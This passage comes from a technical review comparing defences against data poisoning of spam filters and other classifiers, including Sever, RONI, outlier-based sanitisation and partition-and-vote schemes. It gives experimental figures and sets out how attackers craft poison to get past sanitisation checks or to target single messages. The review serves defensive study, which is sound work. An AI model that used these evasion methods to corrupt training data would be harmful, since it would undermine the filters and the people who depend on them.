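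Sever, a method from Diakonikolas and colleagues, removes the examples whose gradients extend furthest along one direction. It also made more errors as the poison increased. When they tested it on 4,137 training emails from the Enron collection, its worst-case error was 13.5 per cent with 3 per cent poison, nearly double the worst-case error with 1 per cent poison.

They traced this to six of the 48 attacks. After the first training run, the classifier already labelled some poisoned emails the way the attacker had, so those emails had a gradient of zero and looked harmless. When the defender removed the other poison and retrained, the classifier began to label these emails differently from the attacker, and their gradients became large. A third round of removal brought the error for all six attacks down to 7.4 per cent or less.

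Li and colleagues compared their method with Sever on the newsgroup posts, giving Sever the true share of poison. Under the strongest of the five main attacks, a support vector machine was 53 per cent accurate without a defence, 66 per cent with Sever and 87 per cent with their method. The kind of poison may explain part of the gap. Sever searches for examples that pull the model in the same direction, as carefully optimised poison does, but posts with random wrong labels pull it in many directions.

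### Which settings would need clean mail?

Nelson and colleagues had already tried a defence without any trusted mail in 2008, the dynamic threshold, which protected ham but left almost all the spam "unsure". Its rule fixes only the balance between two kinds of error, spam that scores below the upper threshold and ham that scores above it. Spam makes up 95% of these errors if there are 19 spam emails and one ham email, but also if there are 1,900 and 100. The rule therefore doesn't limit how much spam the filter fails to recognise.

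| Defence | What the defender must set | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | number of neighbours, share that must agree | neighbours chosen on clean data, share fixed at one half |
| Gradient shaping | maximum gradient length, amount of noise | values recommended for logistic regression |
| Sever | share of data to remove, number of rounds, strength of regularisation | share from the true amount of poison, regularisation from clean data |
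| Dynamic threshold | two error ratios | fixed in advance, two versions tried |
| New method of Li and colleagues | largest number of components to try | raised whenever BIC chose the largest |

Sever's theoretical version removes data until the gradients vary less than a set threshold, rather than removing a fixed share. Choosing that threshold requires knowing how much the gradients of clean data vary.

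The method of Li and colleagues comes closest to needing no clean data. It takes its penalty for each parameter from a formula, but the usual justification for that formula is doubtful for mixtures, as the previous section explained. It also assumes that word counts follow a particular distribution. Li and colleagues suggest trying several distributions and keeping the one that fits best, but with poisoned data, the best fit may partly reflect the poison.

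It is also slower than the simplest alternatives, but not slow enough to matter when building a first filter. With 2,000 poisoned emails in the TREC data, it took 78 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 19 seconds for nearest-neighbour relabelling and 14 for training with gradient shaping.

A defender who prefers one of the other methods could choose its settings by reading and labelling a small sample of mail. If a filter's true accuracy is 85 per cent, its measured accuracy on a sample of 100 emails will typically be off by three or four points. A sample of that size is therefore enough to rule out a very bad setting, but not to choose between two good ones.

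## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the experiments so far tested a defence against an attacker who didn't try to evade it. Miller and colleagues drew their attack emails from the ham model without trying to hide them, and Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence. This favours the defender, because an attacker who knows the rule for discarding suspicious emails also knows which emails will get through. The rule should therefore be judged by how much harm an attacker can do with those emails.

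### Poison built to pass inspection

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured this harm for five methods of sanitisation. Each method scores every training email for oddness, and the defender then removes the oddest 5 per cent of each class. The five scores measure:

- the email's distance from the average of its class
- the same distance, but only along the line joining the two class averages
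- how badly a classifier trained on all the data fits the email
- how much of the email lies outside the main patterns in the data
- the email's distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

The attacks targeted linear classifiers, mainly support vector machines. One classifier, trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection, misclassified 3 per cent of the test mail. After the attacker added poison equal to 3 per cent of the training set, or about 124 emails, it misclassified 24 per cent, even with the most effective of the five defences. Poison equal to 1 per cent of the set raised the error to 13 per cent. None of the older attacks tested got past the defences.

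Two weaknesses made this possible. Some scores compare an email with others like it, so poisoned emails that resemble each other all look normal. The scores based on class averages resist this, because 3 per cent of the data can hardly move an average. But they still accept everything within a certain distance of the average, and the attacker can search that region for the most harmful examples. Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated detector would solve the problem. They argue that, for many kinds of data, an attacker could distort the averages even if the defender had a perfect model of normal data.

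Regularisation did not help either. With the defence based on distance from the class average, more regularisation generally led to more errors, because the classifier became less able to fit both the poison and the clean mail. When the defender trained the classifier in a way the attacker did not expect, the third score on the list greatly reduced the damage, but the other four still failed.

Koh and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker than the sender of ham-like emails. Their attacker can see the clean training mail and the test mail, and can choose the label of each poisoned example as well as its words. They also tried an attack closer to the one considered here, copying test examples into the training data with the opposite label, and found it much less effective.

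The result also doesn't apply directly to naive Bayes. A naive Bayes filter is a linear classifier too, but a poisoned email can only add its own tokens to the filter's counts. If half of the clean training emails are spam and the attack emails are of ordinary length, poison equal to 3 per cent of the training set gives a token share ρ of about 0.06. A typical ham word can then still favour ham by up to 18 to 1. A 90,000-word dictionary email would do far more damage, but it is so far from the average spam email that the first score would very probably expose it.

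### Poison aimed at one item

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) studied attackers who want a classifier to get one chosen item wrong and everything else right. As with ham-like spam, these attackers can't set labels, so they start from examples that already carry the label they want and add a few of the target's features to each. They also estimate how much harm each example does on its own and discard those that do too much, which is roughly the test RONI applies.

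The researchers attacked an image classifier and three security tools: a detector of malicious Android apps, a predictor of which software flaws criminals will exploit, and a predictor of data breaches. None was a spam filter. The table covers the three security tools, and its third column compares overall performance after the attack with performance before it.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Overall performance kept | Successful attacks undone by RONI | Successful attacks undone by target-aware RONI |
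|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detector | 50% | 99% | 0% | 15% |
| Exploit predictor | 6% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Data breach predictor | 34% | 98% | did not finish | 20% |

In tests by Suciu and colleagues, RONI undid none of the attacks. Barreno and colleagues had found that it protected about a fifth of the targets from a well-informed attacker, but their defender had trusted mail for the trial filters. Suciu and colleagues assumed that no clean data were available, so their test is closer to the initial-training scenario. They also chose poison with a low individual impact. Either difference could explain the worse result. RONI was also slow. On the malware detector, they could evaluate it on only 97 successful attacks because it timed out on the others.

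The target-aware version measures a training example's effect on the target alone. This resembles adding last year's voting invitations to RONI's quiz set, and the results suggest doing so would help somewhat. But the defender has to know which item the classifier got wrong, so the method is more useful for tracing poison after a message has gone missing than for preventing the loss. On the exploit predictor, it undid 40 per cent of the successful attacks but also reduced overall performance to 67 per cent of its original level.

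Limiting what the attacker knew or could change worked better. The attack on the malware detector succeeded half the time when the attacker knew all the features, 12 per cent when they knew three fifths and 3 per cent when they knew one fifth. The exploit predictor was hard to poison because the attacker could post tweets but not edit the official databases that supplied its other features. A spam filter that also uses email headers may gain similar protection, to the extent that the attacker can't control their contents.

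### Mislabelling only the borderline texts

Li and colleagues tested their defence, which moves training examples to the class that fits them best, against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker would avoid texts that obviously belong to another class. The test used newsgroup posts on five topics, with 800 training posts per topic. The researchers trained a classifier, then mislabelled the 100 posts in each topic that it classified with the least certainty. In one version of the attack the wrong label was a random topic, and in another it was the topic most easily confused with the right one. For comparison, they also mislabelled 100 random posts per topic.

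| Posts mislabelled | Poison found | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, with defence | Accuracy on the hardest fifth of test posts, no defence | Accuracy on the hardest fifth, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 87% | 73.4% | 90.5% | 69.0% | 84.8% |
| Borderline posts, random wrong topic | 68% | 79.4% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 82.5% |
| Borderline posts, most similar topic | 68% | 78.1% | 90.6% | 60.2% | 81.7% |

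The defence missed about 160 of the 500 borderline posts, compared with about 60 of the random ones, but accuracy after sanitisation was almost the same in all three cases. Borderline posts did less damage because a classifier learns little from a wrong label that almost fits the text. They mainly reduced accuracy on test posts that were also hard to classify.

The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild. The attacker chose from existing posts instead of writing new ones, and did not try different choices against the defence to find the most harmful. Koh and colleagues' results show how much difference such a search can make.

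### What a disguise costs

The same trade-off follows from the way naive Bayes counts words. Suppose an attacker makes the attack emails look more like real spam by drawing only a fraction γ of their words from the ham model and the rest from the clean spam model. The filter then learns this spam probability for word i:

sᵢ′ = (1 − ργ)sᵢ + ργhᵢ.

This is the formula for a pure-ham attack, with ργ replacing ρ as the token share. The borrowed spam words only repeat what the filter would have learned anyway, so they do no harm. The attacker can compensate by sending more mail, but ργ can never exceed γ.

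The next table applies this to the four-word filter. The second column gives the number of attack tokens, per token of clean spam, needed to do as much damage to the word probabilities as a pure-ham attack at ρ = 0.5. The last column gives the average evidence, per token, that an attack email came from the ham model rather than the clean spam model.

| Share of ham words in the attack (γ) | Attack tokens needed per clean spam token | Average evidence for ham per token |
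|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.78 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.28 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.10 |

At γ = 0.5, no amount of mail is enough for the attack to succeed. Even at 0.55, a 30-token email gives odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of ham, so a defender with clean models of both classes could still find most of the attack. An attacker therefore needs a great deal of mail to disguise the attack well.

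The trade-off is weaker when the defender has no clean models and the attacker sends many emails that are each only slightly harmful. In the method of Li and colleagues, a large enough group of half-disguised emails could form its own spam component. That component would fit the emails better than any ham component, so the method would not move them. Li and colleagues did not test this. The attacker would still need several times as much mail as in an undisguised attack, and a sudden surge of spam is a warning sign, at least at retraining.

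This defence fails altogether when the attacker cares about only one message. Suppose a customer's name makes up 20 in every 100,000 ham tokens and has never occurred in 8,000 spam emails of 100 tokens each. With the smoothing that Miller and colleagues used, each occurrence of the name in a message multiplies the odds that the message is ham by about 160 million. Once the name has occurred in 50 spam emails, it multiplies those odds by only about 3. Those 50 emails can consist almost entirely of ordinary spam, so a check for ham-like emails would find little, and the filter's accuracy on other mail hardly changes.

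*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* also argues that targeted attacks in general are harder to detect because they leave overall performance almost intact. The 2025 study adds that an average success rate hides large differences in how hard individual targets are to attack. Li and colleagues' defence also did less well against this kind of poison. They tested it on images that an attacker had altered imperceptibly so that a classifier would later mislabel particular pictures. The attack succeeded 93 per cent of the time without the defence and 46 per cent with it.

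### Letting many filters vote

Sanitisation tries to recognise poison, which a clever attacker can make difficult. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead limit what any single training example can do, whatever it looks like. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the training data into k separate parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based on the example's own content, so adding one example never moves another.
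2. Train one classifier on each part.
3. Let all k classifiers vote on each new item.

An inserted email goes into only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 small spam filters vote on a message, with 95 for ham and 5 for spam, and a tie counts as ham. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 90 by two, so 45 attack emails can at most produce a tie, and the message still gets through. In general, the number of attack emails that the vote is guaranteed to withstand is half the winning side's lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

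The defender can calculate this number without clean data, because the argument also works in reverse, starting from the votes of filters that have already trained on poison. If those filters vote 95 to 5 for ham and the archive contains at most 45 attack emails, the verdict would have been the same without them. The method therefore suits initial training as well as retraining. The defender still has to assume a limit on the number of attack emails, and the guarantee is only that poison didn't change the verdict, which may still be wrong.

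The guarantee from voting also applies to each message separately, so an association could check how many attack emails it would take to block its own election notice. The guarantees of Steinhardt and colleagues concern average error, which a focused attack barely affects.

This defence reduces accuracy because each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 classifiers on about 50 images each. The classifiers were 77 per cent accurate on average, but their combined vote was 96 per cent accurate, and for half of the test images the guarantee covered at least 448 inserted or removed images. On a harder set of 50,000 colour photographs, the combined vote of 50 classifiers was only 70 per cent accurate, and for half of the test photographs the guarantee covered at least nine inserted or removed images. With 1,000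 classifiers, accuracy fell to 45 per cent, so more than half of the test photographs had no guarantee of a correct verdict.

Levine and Feizi also describe a stronger version in which every classifier learns from all the data but sees only its own part's labels. That version is designed for attackers who change only the labels, so it doesn't fit this attack, in which the attacker writes the emails.

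Naive Bayes suits the basic method in some ways. The proof requires that the same data always produce the same classifier. Levine and Feizi had to sort the images and fix the random numbers used in training to achieve this with neural networks, but a filter that only counts words does it automatically. Training many small filters also takes hardly any longer than training one large one, since each email is still counted once.

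But the guarantee is small compared with the attacks described earlier. It would cover 101 dictionary emails only with a lead of 202 votes, so a collection of 10,000 emails would have to be split among at least 202 filters, with about 50 emails each, and the filters would have to agree almost unanimously. Covering 20,000 pure-ham emails would take at least 40,000 filters, more than the number of emails in the poisoned training set. Voting would not help much against that attack in practice, because the poison would spread evenly over the parts and make up about the same share of the spam tokens in each small filter's training data as in the single large filter's.

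Li and colleagues compared voting with their own method on images, using only five classifiers to save computing time. Five votes can guarantee a classification against at most two poisoned images. The attacks used hundreds or thousands, so the comparison shows only how voting performs beyond its guarantee. On one set of colour photographs, voting lowered accuracy on clean data from 86 to 80 per cent. Under the strongest attack, voting was 78 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for a single undefended classifier and 84 per cent for Li and colleagues' method. On another set, voting did worse than no defence at every attack strength.

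A different way of voting may not improve the guarantee much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is right, splitting the data and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from classifiers that need less data.

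### Newer studies of spam classifiers

Recent work on other kinds of spam classifier adds little to the comparison of the two scenarios. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tests detectors built on language models against what it calls data poisoning. To simulate this, the researchers trained a detector on one collection, such as Ling-Spam, and tested it on another, such as Enron. They inserted no poison, so the test measures how well a detector copes with unfamiliar mail. Their other attack is a good-word attack rather than poisoning, because it adds "magic words" to the messages being classified. They found these words by probing a support vector machine.

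In their 2026 experiment on Spambase, Costa and colleagues added all the poison to a single training set, with no earlier filter or separate batch for a defender to use. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who knows what type of classifier the victim uses, but not how the victim trains it. This attacker changes the classification of one item by flipping training labels, which the sender of ham-like emails can't do.

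The token-share arithmetic doesn't apply to a filter built on a language model, because such a filter doesn't learn by counting words. The voting guarantee still applies, since its proof makes no assumption about how the individual classifiers learn. But the defender would have to train a separate model for each vote, and a guarantee against 100 attack emails would require at least 200 models.
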